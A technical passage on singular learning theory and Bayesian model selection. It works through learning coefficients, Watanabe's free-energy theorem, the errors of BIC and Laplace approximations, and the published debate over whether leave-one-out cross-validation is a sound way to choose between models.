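The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. Apart from the logarithm, halving the tolerance divides the prior mass by $2^\lambda$. Equivalently, as Watanabe writes it, $\lambda$ is the limit of $\log V(\varepsilon)/\log\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Putting this form of $V$ into the integral and taking minus the logarithm gives a penalty of

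$$\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+\text{constant}.$$

With one parameter and $K=\frac12\theta^2$, the condition $K\le\varepsilon$ means $|\theta|\le\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The prior mass of this interval is of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=1$. With $d$ such parameters, the near-optimal region is a ball of radius $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda=\frac d2$, as in BIC.

Now take the product model, in which $Y$ is normal with mean $ab$ and variance 1, and let the true mean be 0. Give $a$ and $b$ independent uniform priors on $[-1,1]$. The condition $\frac12a^2b^2\le\varepsilon$ means $|ab|\le t$ with $t=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, and a short integration gives

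$$V(\varepsilon)=t\left(1+\log\tfrac1t\right).$$

This is of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$. *Math for AI safety* uses the same cross-shaped region to introduce $\lambda$ and $m$. The model has two parameters but the exponent of a one-parameter model, and the logarithm makes the near-optimal region even larger. The extra mass lies along the arms of the cross.

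The same method explains a simulation result. When Drton and Plummer fitted a two-component normal mixture to standard normal data, the slope that theory predicted was −1.5, which corresponds to $\lambda=\frac34$. Write $s=\alpha\mu_1+(1-\alpha)\mu_2$ for the mean of the mixture and $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_2$ for the gap between the components. When both component means are near zero, the excess loss is approximately

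$$K\approx\tfrac12s^2+\tfrac14\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2\delta^4.$$

$K$ stays below $\varepsilon$ only if $s$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\delta$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, while the weight $\alpha$ is nearly free. The prior mass is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\cdot\varepsilon^{1/4}=\varepsilon^{3/4}$. In this exponent, $s$ contributes $1/2$, as each parameter does in a regular model, $\delta$ contributes half that, and $\alpha$ contributes almost nothing. The other best parameter values, where one component has no weight, add only a mass of order $\varepsilon$.

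### The product model at 1,000 observations

The product model is simple enough for an exact calculation. Suppose 1,000 observations have a mean of exactly 0. We can compare three models: the fixed distribution $N(0,1)$, which has no parameters; the product model with uniform priors on $[-1,1]$; and an identified model whose only parameter is the mean $\mu$, with a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$.

The likelihood at mean $\mu$, relative to the likelihood at 0, is $e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. For the identified model, the evidence relative to $N(0,1)$ is

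$$\int_{-1}^{1}\tfrac12e^{-n\mu^2/2}\,d\mu\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}=0.0396,$$

and minus its logarithm is a penalty of 3.23 nats. For the product model, the priors on $a$ and $b$ imply that $\mu=ab$ has prior density $\frac12\log(1/|\mu|)$. The relative evidence is then

$$\int_{-1}^{1}\tfrac12\log\frac1{|\mu|}\,e^{-n\mu^2/2}\,d\mu\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}\cdot\frac{\log n+\gamma+\log2}{2}=0.162,$$

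where $\gamma\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant. The penalty is 1.82 nats. BIC with two parameters gives $\log1000=6.91$. The prior mass $V(1/n)$ on its own comes close to the exact answers: it is 0.184 for the product model and 0.045 for the identified one, which correspond to 1.69 and 3.11 nats.

| Observations | Product model | Identified model | BIC, two parameters |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.61 |
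| 1,000 | 1.82 | 3.23 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.66 | 6.68 | 13.82 |

At 1,000 observations, BIC implies a Bayes factor of 1,000 to 1 in favor of $N(0,1)$ over the product model, but the exact Bayes factor is about 6 to 1. Counting one parameter instead of two lowers the BIC penalty to 3.45 nats, which is close to the identified model's exact penalty but still 1.63 nats too high for the product model. The gap between the two models' exact penalties grows slowly with sample size, because $\lambda$ is $\frac12$ in both and only the multiplicity differs.

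The product model has the smaller penalty only because $a$ and $b$ induce a prior on the mean that has infinite density at 0. Both models contain the same distributions, namely every normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean between −1 and 1. With the prior density $\frac12\log(1/|\mu|)$ on the mean, the identified model would also have a penalty of 1.82 nats.

The advantage therefore depends on the true mean. The induced density is higher than the uniform one only for means within $1/e\approx0.37$ of zero. If the true mean and the sample mean were both 0.5, the product model's penalty against $N(0.5,1)$ would be 3.59 nats, 0.36 more than the identified model's, even though the product model would still have a redundant direction there. A lack of identification therefore lowers the penalty only at distributions that an unusually large share of the parameter values represent. In the usual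 models these are the simple distributions, such as those where a product equals zero or a mixture's components coincide.

### Poles and resolution of singularities

Estimating volumes by eye becomes hopeless once the best parameters form a complicated set. The general method uses the zeta function of the model,

$$\zeta(z)=\int K(\theta)^z\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where $z$ is a complex number. The integral converges when the real part of $z$ is positive, and there is exactly one way to extend the function to the rest of the complex plane, apart from isolated poles where it becomes infinite. The largest pole is at $z=-\lambda$, and its order is $m$. To see the link with volume, rewrite the integral as $\int\varepsilon^z\,dV(\varepsilon)$. If $V(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon^\lambda$ for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, this equals $\lambda/(z+\lambda)$, which has a pole at $-\lambda$. An extra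 factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in $V$ raises the order of the pole by one.

For the product model, the integral separates into two identical ones:

$$\zeta(z)=2^{-z}\left(\int_0^1a^{2z}\,da\right)^2=\frac{2^{-z}}{(2z+1)^2}.$$

The pole at $z=-\frac12$ has order 2, which again gives $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$. For the identified model, the denominator is $2z+1$ instead of $(2z+1)^2$, so the multiplicity is 1.

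This calculation was easy because $a^2b^2$ is a product of powers of single coordinates. Most excess losses are not. Resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, supplies a change of variables $\theta=g(u)$ that puts any analytic excess loss into this form. (An analytic function is one that equals a convergent power series near every point.) The new variables may need several overlapping coordinate patches. As Watanabe states the result, in each patch

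$$K(g(u))=u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d},\qquad\varphi(g(u))\,|g'(u)|=b(u)\,|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|,$$

where the exponents are whole numbers, $|g'(u)|$ is the factor by which the change of variables stretches volume, and $b(u)$ is positive. Each variable with $k_j>0$ then contributes an integral of $|u_j|^{2k_jz+h_j}$, whose first pole is at $z=-(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. The learning coefficient is the smallest of these ratios:

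$$\lambda=\min_{\text{patches}}\ \min_j\ \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}.$$

The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of variables that attain this minimum in a single patch. A large $k_j$ means the loss is very flat, which lowers $\lambda$, while a large $h_j$ means there is little prior volume near $u_j=0$, which raises $\lambda$. Different changes of variables for the same model give the same $\lambda$ and $m$.

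Even the regular loss $\frac12(x^2+y^2)$ needs a change of variables, because it is a sum. Setting $x=u$ and $y=uv$ turns it into $\frac12u^2(1+v^2)$. The factor $1+v^2$ is never zero, so it does not affect the exponents. The area element becomes $|u|\,du\,dv$, so $k=1$ and $h=1$ for $u$, and the ratio is $(1+1)/2=1$. This is half the parameter count, as expected for a regular loss.

Watanabe works through a harder case, which arises from a small neural network with three parameters:

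$$K(a,b,c)=(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4.$$

His resolution has four patches. One of them keeps $a$ and $b$ and replaces $c$ with a new variable $w$, defined by $c=ab(bw-1)$. Then $ab+c=ab^2w$, and the excess loss becomes $a^2b^4(w^2+1)$. The volume factor is $|ab^2|$. The ratio for $a$ is $(1+1)/2=1$ and the ratio for $b$ is $(2+1)/4=\frac34$. No other patch gives a smaller ratio, so $\lambda=\frac34$ and $m=1$, and BIC's coefficient of $\frac32$ is twice the correct value.

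### The free-energy theorem

Watanabe's theorem states that the volume calculation survives the sampling noise. As $n$ grows,

$$F_n=nL_n(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+R_n,$$

where $R_n$ is a random remainder that neither grows nor vanishes but settles into a fixed distribution. If the true distribution is regular for the model and the prior is positive at the best parameter, then $\lambda=\frac d2$ and $m=1$, and the two leading terms are those of BIC. Otherwise, as long as the prior density is positive and finite on the best parameters, $\lambda$ is at most $\frac d2$ and does not depend on the prior. Priors that vanish or become infinite there can change it.

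The theorem has four main conditions, besides independent observations. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded region whose boundary analytic functions define. The prior density must be the product of a smooth positive function and a nonnegative analytic one. The log density ratio

$$f(x,\theta)=\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta_0)}{p(x\mid\theta)}$$

must be analytic in $\theta$ and have enough finite moments. Finally, there must be a constant $c$ such that

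$$\mathbb{E}[f(X,\theta)^2]\le c\,K(\theta)$$

for all parameters close to optimal. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give a recent statement of the theorem for data with finitely many possible values, and they call this last condition relatively finite variance. They also require some prior mass on parameters that are nearly but not exactly optimal, since otherwise the pole that defines $\lambda$ would not exist.

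The variance condition limits the noise. For a fixed parameter, $nK_n$ differs from its mean $nK$ by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{cnK}$. Where $nK$ is around 1, the noise is also around 1, so it changes the evidence by a constant factor. Where $nK$ is large, the noise is comparatively small and can't offset the parameter's poor fit. In the product example, a sample mean one standard error away from zero would lower the identified model's penalty by half a nat at any sample size. The full proof has to control the noise at all parameters at once. Resolution helps here too, because the same change of variables factors $f$ into a product of powers times a well-behaved function.

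According to Watanabe, the variance condition holds whenever the true distribution is realizable or regular, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the data are standard normal in two dimensions, and the model is a normal distribution whose mean lies on the unit circle. Every angle is equally good, but different angles give different distributions. The log likelihoods of two opposite angles differ by a random amount with standard deviation $2\sqrt n$, about 63 nats at 1,000 observations, so the theorem's $L_n(\theta_0)$ has no single value. The variance condition excludes such cases because, as Troiani and Murfet point out, it forces all best parameters to give the same distribution.

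Drton and Plummer explain that the maximized fit $L_n(\hat\theta)$ can safely replace the unknown $L_n(\theta_0)$ in reduced-rank regression, factor analysis and latent class models, where the difference in total log likelihood stays bounded. In normal mixtures with no bound on the component means, this difference can grow like $\log\log n$. Normal mixtures also fail the theorem's analyticity condition as stated, though Watanabe extended the result to mixtures with a known common variance.

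The remainder $R_n$ matters in practice. For the product model at 1,000 observations, $\frac12\log n-\log\log n$ is 1.52, but the exact value is 1.82. Closing the gap requires both adding the constant 0.47 and replacing $\log\log n$ with $\log(\log n+1.27)$. Nobody has such formulas for most singular models, and Drton and Plummer knew of no successful approximation beyond the leading terms in any singular model of statistical interest.

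### When the evidence does not change

A parameter enters the marginal likelihood only through the distribution it represents. Drton and Plummer make this explicit by writing the marginal likelihood as an integral over distributions $\pi$ instead of parameters,

$$p(X^n)=\int p(X^n\mid\pi)\,d\Pi(\pi),$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior that $\varphi$ induces on the distributions. Two models with the same $\Pi$ have the same evidence for every dataset, even if one is identifiable and the other is not. The same is true of the posterior predictive distribution, and hence of LOO. Some kinds of non-identification therefore have no effect on either score.

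Making the labels of a mixture model identifiable does not change the evidence if the prior treats the components alike. With four components, for example, an analyst could require $\mu_1<\mu_2<\mu_3<\mu_4$. This constraint keeps 1/24 of the parameter space, and renormalising the prior multiplies its density there by 24, so the two changes cancel exactly.

A one-mode Laplace approximation makes only half of this adjustment, because it uses the prior density of the unrestricted model but integrates around only one of the 24 peaks. If the peaks are well separated, its estimate of the log evidence is too low by $\log24=3.18$ nats. When four components are compared with three, the error lowers the larger model's log Bayes factor by $\log24-\log6=1.39$ nats, which is a factor of 4 in the Bayes factor. Adding the logarithm of the number of peaks corrects the error, unless two components nearly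 coincide. In that case, the peaks that differ only by swapping those two components merge, and the full correction is too large.

An extra parameter leaves the evidence unchanged if it never influences the data and is independent of the other parameters in the prior, because its prior integrates to 1. BIC nevertheless adds a penalty of $\frac12\log n$ for it, or 3.45 nats at 1,000 observations. Standard practice avoids this by counting the dimension of the set of distributions instead of the number of parameters. This corrects the penalty for redundant parameters, but not at points where the geometry is singular. The two-component mixture has three parameters and a three-dimensional set of distributions, but its learning coefficient on standard normal data is $\frac34$, not the $\frac32$ that BIC assumes.

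Lotfi and colleagues describe a second common version of the Laplace approximation, which uses the peak of the posterior instead of the likelihood and includes the curvature of the prior in the Hessian. A redundant parameter with a normal prior then adds no penalty, because its prior density at the peak and its Gaussian volume multiply to 1. The determinant is no longer zero, so the formula gives a finite answer in many singular models, but that answer can be inaccurate. For example, if $a$ and $b$ in the product model have independent standard normal priors, and the 1,000 observations again have a sample mean of exactly 0, the posterior peaks at the origin, where the likelihood has no curvature. The approximation therefore treats both parameters as redundant and gives a penalty of 0 nats, while the exact penalty is 2.24. It penalizes the singular model too little in this example, whereas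 BIC penalizes it too much.

Copies can also interact with the choice of prior, as Lotfi and colleagues show with a one-parameter model. Each observation is normal with mean $\sin w$ and variance 1, and $w$ has a uniform prior on $[-\alpha,\alpha]$. The likelihood repeats every $2\pi$ because the sine does. Widening the prior therefore adds good and bad values of $w$ in nearly constant proportions, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly flat. It is exactly the same for every $\alpha$ that is a whole multiple of $\pi$, because the interval then contains only complete periods.

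The one-mode Laplace estimate falls instead. It is the volume of a single peak multiplied by the prior density $1/(2\alpha)$, so its logarithm falls by 0.69 nats each time $\alpha$ doubles. If the sample mean is strictly between −1 and 1, there are two peaks in every period. The estimate therefore misses one of two equal peaks at $\alpha=\pi$ and 19 of 20 at $\alpha=10\pi$, where the error is 3.0 nats. An analyst who used it to set the width of the prior would choose a narrow one, although the exact evidence doesn't favor one. In Fong and Holmes's straight-line example, by contrast, widening the vague slope prior added only slopes that fit badly, and the exact evidence did fall. A fall in the Laplace estimate therefore doesn't show whether the exact evidence is falling too.

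Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the approximation is risky for tuning the prior scale of neural networks, whose posteriors have many peaks. The risk depends on whether the extra peaks are copies of the same distribution or different solutions. There may be a formula for the number of copies, but nobody can count the different solutions.

### An 8 by 8 matrix factorization

Watanabe's matrix factorization experiment uses a model that has both redundant directions and singular points, and whose learning coefficients are known. Each observation is an 8 by 8 matrix $X$ that equals $AB$ plus independent standard normal noise in every entry. Here $A$ is 8 by $H$ and $B$ is $H$ by 8, so the fitted rank is at most $H$. All entries of $A$ and $B$ have normal priors with standard deviation 10. The true $AB$ is a diagonal matrix with two ones and six zeros on its diagonal, so its rank is 2. Watanabe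 drew 200 samples of 200 matrices each and fitted the model with $H=2$ and with $H=6$ to test estimates of both predictive loss and free energy.

| Fitted rank $H$ | Parameters | Half the parameters | Half the dimension | Learning coefficient $\lambda$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 96 | 48 | 30 | 24 |

The dimension in the fourth column is the dimension of the set of $M$ by $N$ matrices with rank at most $H$. As in reduced-rank regression, inserting an invertible $H$ by $H$ matrix and its inverse between $A$ and $B$ leaves the product unchanged, so $H^2$ directions are redundant. Half the dimension is therefore $(MH+HN-H^2)/2$. The paper prints $N^2$ in place of $H^2$, but this must be a misprint, because the formula with $N^2$ gives −16 at rank 2, while the paper's stated values of 14 and 30 follow from $H^2$. Drton and Plummer give the same dimension in the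 form $H(M+N-H)$.

At the correct rank, $\lambda$ equals half the number of directions left after removing the redundant ones. At rank 6, removing the redundant directions lowers $\lambda$ by 18, from 48 to 30, and it falls by a further 6 because the true matrix has lower rank than the model allows. If the true matrix had rank 6, the pairs $(A,B)$ that produce it would form a 36-dimensional set, with one pair for each invertible 6 by 6 matrix. Because its rank is only 2, the set is larger. Its largest piece, where $A$ and $B$ both have rank 4, has 48 dimensions. The loss curves upward in the remaining $96-48=48$ directions, which would give $\lambda=24$. Points where the loss is flatter than quadratic could lower $\lambda$ further, as the fourth power of $b$ does in the small neural network, but they do not here, because the exact value is also 24.

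With 200 observations, $\log n$ is 5.3, so BIC based on the dimension overstates the leading penalty at rank 6 by $6\times5.3\approx32$ nats. Moving from rank 2 to rank 6 should add about 53 nats to the penalty, but BIC adds 85. This agrees with Drton and Plummer's report that BIC tends to select ranks that are too small in simulation studies.

The coefficient $\lambda$ depends on both the model and the true distribution. For a regression with five outcomes and three predictors, a model that allows the coefficient matrix to have rank up to 3 has $\lambda=7.5$ if the true rank is 3. Drton and Plummer list 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5 for true ranks of 2, 1 and 0. An analyst trying to find the rank does not know which value to use.

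### Exact methods for finding the learning coefficient

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but computing one is usually impractical. Most known coefficients come from separate proofs for each family of models. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, list results for mixtures, three-layer networks, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, linear networks of any depth (2024) and factor analysis (2025). They also give the first deterministic algorithm that finds $\lambda$ exactly at a given point for any polynomial excess loss in two parameters. The coefficient for the whole model is the smallest of these local values.

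The algorithm computes $\lambda$ from the polynomial's Newton polygon. Each term $x^iy^j$ gives a point $(i,j)$, and the polygon is the convex hull of the quadrants above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal enters this region at $(\delta,\delta)$, then in favorable coordinates $\lambda=1/\delta$. For the product model the only point is $(2,2)$, so $\delta=2$ and $\lambda=\frac12$. For $x^2+y^2$ the diagonal crosses the segment from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$ at $(1,1)$, so $\delta=1$ and $\lambda=1$.

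In unfavorable coordinates, the polygon gives the wrong $\lambda$. If only the difference between two parameters affects the data, the excess loss is proportional to $(y-x)^2=x^2-2xy+y^2$. Its polygon has the same boundary as that of $x^2+y^2$, which would give $\lambda=1$, but one direction is redundant, so the true value is $\frac12$. Replacing $y$ by $y+x$ turns the loss into $y^2$, whose polygon gives the right value. Alexander Varchenko showed in 1976 how to search for such substitutions, but for some polynomials the search never ends. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify those cases and treat them separately, so the algorithm always stops.

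They applied it to small networks that use powers as activation functions and repeat the same two weights in every layer. In some of these networks, adding layers lowered $\lambda$, so the deeper network had the smaller penalty. For models with more parameters and no known formula, researchers still have to estimate $\lambda$ by posterior sampling, and they can use the exact values in two dimensions to check those estimates.

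## Why the same coefficient leads to different choices of model

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ sets the complexity penalty in the free energy, and it also sets the predictive cost of complexity. The two scores can still choose different models, because they give this cost different weights. To leading order, Watanabe shows that the expected scores are

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]\approx nL(\theta_0)+\lambda\log n,\qquad n\,\mathbb{E}[G_n]\approx nL(\theta_0)+\lambda,$$

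where $L(\theta_0)$ is the expected loss at the best parameter.

The factor of $\log n$ comes from the learning curve. After $k$ observations, the expected loss exceeds $L(\theta_0)$ by about $\lambda/k$, and these excesses add up to roughly $\lambda\log n$ over the whole sample. The generalization loss contains only the last excess, about $\lambda/n$. When both scores are expressed as totals over $n$ observations, they therefore differ by about $\lambda(\log n-1)$ nats for a single model. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025) proves a relation of this form between the expected values of WBIC and WAIC, with a further correction for the variance of the log likelihoods.

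### The disagreement window

Suppose model B is larger than model A, with a learning coefficient that is higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Let $g$ be B's gain in fit, meaning the amount by which its best expected loss per observation is lower than A's. B has the lower expected generalization loss when

$$g>\frac{\Delta\lambda}{n},$$

and the lower expected free energy when

$$g>\frac{\Delta\lambda\log n}{n}.$$

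For gains between these two thresholds, LOO tends to choose B while the marginal likelihood tends to choose A.

In the matrix factorization experiment, which had 200 observations, the coefficients were 14 for rank 2 and 24 for rank 6. Both ranks could reproduce the true matrix, so the gain from using rank 6 was zero. If the gain were larger and the coefficients stayed the same, cross-validation would favor rank 6 once the gain exceeded $10/200=0.05$ nats per observation. The threshold for marginal likelihood would be $10\times5.3/200=0.265$, where $5.3\approx\log 200$. BIC uses half the dimension, 14 and 30, in place of the coefficients, so its threshold would be 0.42.

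| Gain per observation | Generalization loss | Free energy | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | smaller model | smaller model | smaller model |
| 0.05 to 0.265 | larger model | smaller model | smaller model |
| 0.265 to 0.42 | larger model | larger model | smaller model |
| above 0.42 | larger model | larger model | larger model |

The second row shows a real disagreement, but the one in the third row is spurious because the exact marginal likelihood would select the same model as LOO. AIC makes a similar error at the lower threshold, where it requires a gain of 0.08 instead of 0.05 because it uses the same half-dimensions. In Watanabe's simulation, the average generalization loss was 0.046 higher at rank 6 than at rank 2, close to the predicted 0.05.

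Marginal likelihood and cross-validation eventually choose the same model as data accumulate, but slowly. With a gain of 0.05 and the same coefficients, the larger model predicts better from 200 observations onward, but the marginal likelihood switches to it only at about 1,460. In general, if the marginal likelihood switches at sample size $n$, the larger model has predicted better since about $n/\log n$ observations.

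Two earlier examples allow a rough check of the formula. In the Fourier regression of Lotfi and colleagues, the larger model predicted better from about 50 observations onward, and the marginal likelihood began to favor it at 297. Dividing 297 by its logarithm gives 52. The agreement may be partly luck, since the formula ignores the badly matched prior in that example. The formula fails for the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, where the marginal likelihood switched to the larger model at about 310,000 characters. The formula implies that the larger model should start predicting better near 25,000 characters, but it did so at about 100,000. Many of the character pairs the larger model uses are rare, so its learning curve had probably not yet reached the form $\lambda/n$.

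### Competition between regions of one posterior

The same conflict can arise inside a single singular model. Suppose its parameter space has two separate regions of low loss. Integrating the prior times the likelihood over one region $W$ gives a local free energy,

$$F_n(W)\approx nL_W+\lambda_W\log n,$$

where $L_W$ is the lowest expected loss in the region and $\lambda_W$ is the learning coefficient there. The posterior probability of the region is proportional to $e^{-F_n(W)}$. If the loss at the bottom of every region were an ordinary quadratic bowl, all regions would have $\lambda_W=\frac d2$ and the penalties would cancel. In a singular model they can differ, so the posterior may concentrate on a region that fits slightly worse but has a smaller coefficient.

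If a simple region has an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=2$, and an exact region contains the truth and has $\lambda=10$, the simple region leads by $8\log n-0.01n$ nats in log marginal likelihood.

| Observations | Lead of the simple region (nats) | Expected excess loss, simple region | Expected excess loss, exact region |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 35.8 | 0.0300 | 0.1000 |
| 800 | 45.5 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
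| 3,000 | 34.1 | 0.0107 | 0.0033 |
| 7,100 | −0.1 | 0.0103 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | −26.3 | 0.0102 | 0.0010 |

The exact region predicts better from 800 observations onward, but the posterior stays in the simple region until about 7,100. The simple region's lead is largest at 800 observations, when it reaches 45 nats, because new observations favor the exact region on average only after that point. Erasing that lead takes another 6,300 observations. Just before the posterior switches regions, the model's excess loss is about seven times what it would be if the posterior were restricted to the exact region.

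Scoring the model by LOO does not shorten the delay, because LOO evaluates predictions from the whole posterior, which already weights the regions by their marginal likelihoods. If the analyst instead treated the same two regions as separate models, LOO would tend to choose the exact one soon after 800 observations.

The learning coefficient of the whole model is 10, because the theory describes the limit of infinite data, but at 3,000 observations the model behaves like one with $\lambda=2$ and a small permanent misfit. The sample size at which the posterior switches also varies between samples. If the observations are normal with variance 1 and their mean is slightly wrong in the simple region, the difference in log likelihood has a standard deviation of about 12 nats at 7,100 observations, which is enough to make the switch happen about 1,300 observations earlier or later.

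### Where the leading-order formulas stop being reliable

At ordinary sample sizes, the terms that these formulas omit can be as large as the ones they keep. For the product model at 1,000 observations, the omitted terms lower the penalty from 3.45 nats to 1.82. If the omitted terms of two models differ by 20 nats, the upper threshold at 200 observations moves by 0.1. The leading terms cannot rank two models that have the same fit and the same $\lambda$, as the product model and the identified model of the mean do when the true mean is 0.

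The thresholds also apply to averages over many samples. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ enough to produce an average gain of $g$ per observation, the total gain in one sample has mean $gn$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2gn}$. With 200 observations, the total gain is $10\pm4.5$ nats at the lower threshold and $53\pm10$ at the upper one, so if the average gain is close to either threshold, the gain in a particular dataset can fall on the wrong side of it.

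The formula can be inaccurate when the true distribution is very close to a simpler one. In the regression with five outcomes and three predictors, the rank-3 model has $\lambda=5.5$ if the true rank is 1 and 6.5 if it is 2, however weak the second component is. Until the sample is large enough to reveal that component, the penalty will be close to the one for rank 1, and the formula with 6.5 will be inaccurate.

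### When both models contain the truth

If both models contain the true distribution, the gain is zero, and both expected scores favor the model with the smaller coefficient, but with very different strength. The difference in free energy grows like $\Delta\lambda\log n$, so the Bayes factor in favor of that model grows roughly like $n^{\Delta\lambda}$. The difference in total LOO loss has an average of $\Delta\lambda$ at every large sample size, and its random variation does not shrink as $n$ grows.

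The simplest case is a regular model with one unnecessary parameter. Let $z$ be the estimate of that parameter divided by its standard error, so that $z$ has a standard normal distribution in large samples. Watanabe's expansions imply that the total LOO loss of the larger model exceeds that of the smaller one by

$$1-\tfrac12z^2.$$

This has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. LOO and AIC select the larger model when $z^2>2$, which happens in about 16% of samples whether there are a thousand observations or a billion. BIC does so when $z^2>\log n$, which happens in 3.2% of samples at 100 observations, 0.9% at 1,000 and 0.02% at a million. With ten unnecessary predictors that are uncorrelated with each other, LOO would include at least one of them 82% of the time.

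These mistakes make predictions only slightly worse. The larger model's unnecessary parameter raises the loss per prediction by $z^2/(2n)$. Averaged over all samples, including those in which LOO chooses correctly, selecting by LOO raises the loss by about $0.29/n$ nats per prediction. Always using the larger model would raise it by $0.5/n$. At 1,000 observations, the increase from selecting by LOO is about 0.0003 nats.

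### Consistency against predictive efficiency

A selection method is consistent if its probability of choosing the smallest true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. Fong and Holmes cite Jun Shao's 1993 result that LOO is inconsistent for linear models. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation is consistent only if $p/n$ approaches 1, so the training set's share of the data must shrink to 0.

The example with one unnecessary parameter shows why. Suppose each split trains on $t$ observations and tests on the others, and we average over all splits. To leading order, the larger model then wins when

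$$z^2>1+\frac nt.$$

LOO has $t\approx n$ and a threshold of 2. Training on half the data raises the threshold to 3 and lowers the error rate to 8%. Training on a tenth raises the threshold to 11 and lowers the error rate to 0.09%. For any fixed training fraction, the error rate stays the same as $n$ grows. It goes to zero only if $n/t$ grows without bound. With $t=n/\log n$, the threshold is $1+\log n$, slightly stricter than BIC's.

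A higher threshold makes it easier to miss a parameter that is small but real. Suppose the true value of the extra parameter is about 2.6 standard errors at 1,000 observations. BIC then omits it about half the time, and the expected loss from selection is $2.0/n$ nats per prediction, which is BIC's worst case at that sample size. BIC's worst case is $3.9/n$ at a million observations, while LOO's is about $0.8/n$ at any large sample size. BIC's worst-case loss still shrinks as data accumulate, but more slowly than LOO's.

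Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that every consistent criterion has a weakness of this kind in regression, because it cannot be minimax-rate optimal. A method is minimax-rate optimal if its largest average error over a class of possible regression functions shrinks as fast as that of any other method. AIC has this property. Song (2020), in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, retraces the argument and shows that if a candidate with $m$ parameters is true, AIC's largest average squared error is at most a constant times $m/n$. Yang also proved that Bayesian model averaging, which weights the candidates by their posterior probabilities, cannot be minimax-rate optimal.

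*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes a partial solution that uses the data to judge whether one of the candidate models is adequate or the truth is too complex for all of them, then applies BIC in the first case and AIC in the second. If it distinguishes the two cases correctly, it is asymptotically efficient in both. This is compatible with Yang's theorem because efficiency concerns a fixed truth as the sample grows, while a minimax criterion allows the worst possible truth to change with the sample size.

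### Does the inconsistency of LOO matter?

*Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2018) illustrates these limitations with three examples in which the data fit a simple hypothesis perfectly. In the first, the hypothesis is a general law such as "all ravens are black", under which the probability $\theta$ of a confirming case is 1. The rival model gives $\theta$ a beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$. If every observation confirms the law, the support for it from leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) approaches $b$ nats as observations accumulate. With a uniform prior, $a=b=1$, so this limit is a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The Bayes factor after $n$ observations is $n+1$, so a thousand black ravens favor the law by 1,001 to 1.

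The limit $b$ is the rival model's learning coefficient. Near $\theta=1$ the excess loss is about $1-\theta$, and the prior mass within $\varepsilon$ of 1 is of order $\varepsilon^b$, so $\lambda=b$. The log Bayes factor grows like $b\log n$ and the LOO difference approaches $b$, as the two expansions imply. The prior affects LOO even in the limit because $b$ determines whether the prior density vanishes, stays finite or becomes infinite at the best parameter. With $a=b=\frac12$, the LOO difference favours the law by 0.69 nats after one black raven and falls toward 0.5 as more are observed.

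In the other two examples, a coin lands heads exactly half the time and a normal sample has a mean of exactly 0. In both, LOO's support for the simple hypothesis approaches one nat, whatever the parameters of the prior. This is the maximum of $1-\frac12z^2$, reached at $z=0$, so no large dataset could give more support. Gronau and Wagenmakers note that Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor, described evidence of this size as "not worth more than a bare comment". They attribute the problem to LOO letting both models use all but one of the observations before each test, which greatly helps the flexible model but cannot help a hypothesis with nothing to estimate.

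Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of “Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection”*, reply that this property is well known and essentially unimportant. When the simple hypothesis is true, fitting the larger model to the data eventually gives the same predictions. They see little difference between reporting that a coin is fair and reporting the larger model with an estimate of $\theta$ close to one half. If LOO does not clearly separate the models, they recommend averaging or expanding them rather than selecting one. For prediction they usually prefer the larger model, if it passes its checks, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty. They also object to treating the LOO difference as a single number, since it is an estimate and needs a standard error.

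Vehtari and colleagues suggest changing the examples so that the larger model is true but very close to the simpler one. This shows a risk of the strong support that Gronau and Wagenmakers want. If one raven in 10,000 is not black, a sample of 1,000 will contain only black ravens about 90% of the time, and the Bayes factor will then favor a false law by 1,001 to 1. That number is still correct as a comparison with a uniform prior on $\theta$, which gives little probability to values so close to 1. LOO would also do badly here. Vehtari and colleagues concede that cross-validation is poor at selecting between models with nearly equal predictions, and that it may need far more data to detect a small difference than parameter estimation would.

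In their *Rejoinder* (2019), Gronau and Wagenmakers answer that prediction is not the main aim in their field. The parameters of a psychological model stand for mental processes, and researchers may need evidence that an experiment left one of those processes unchanged. A close estimate of the effect is not evidence that it is exactly zero.

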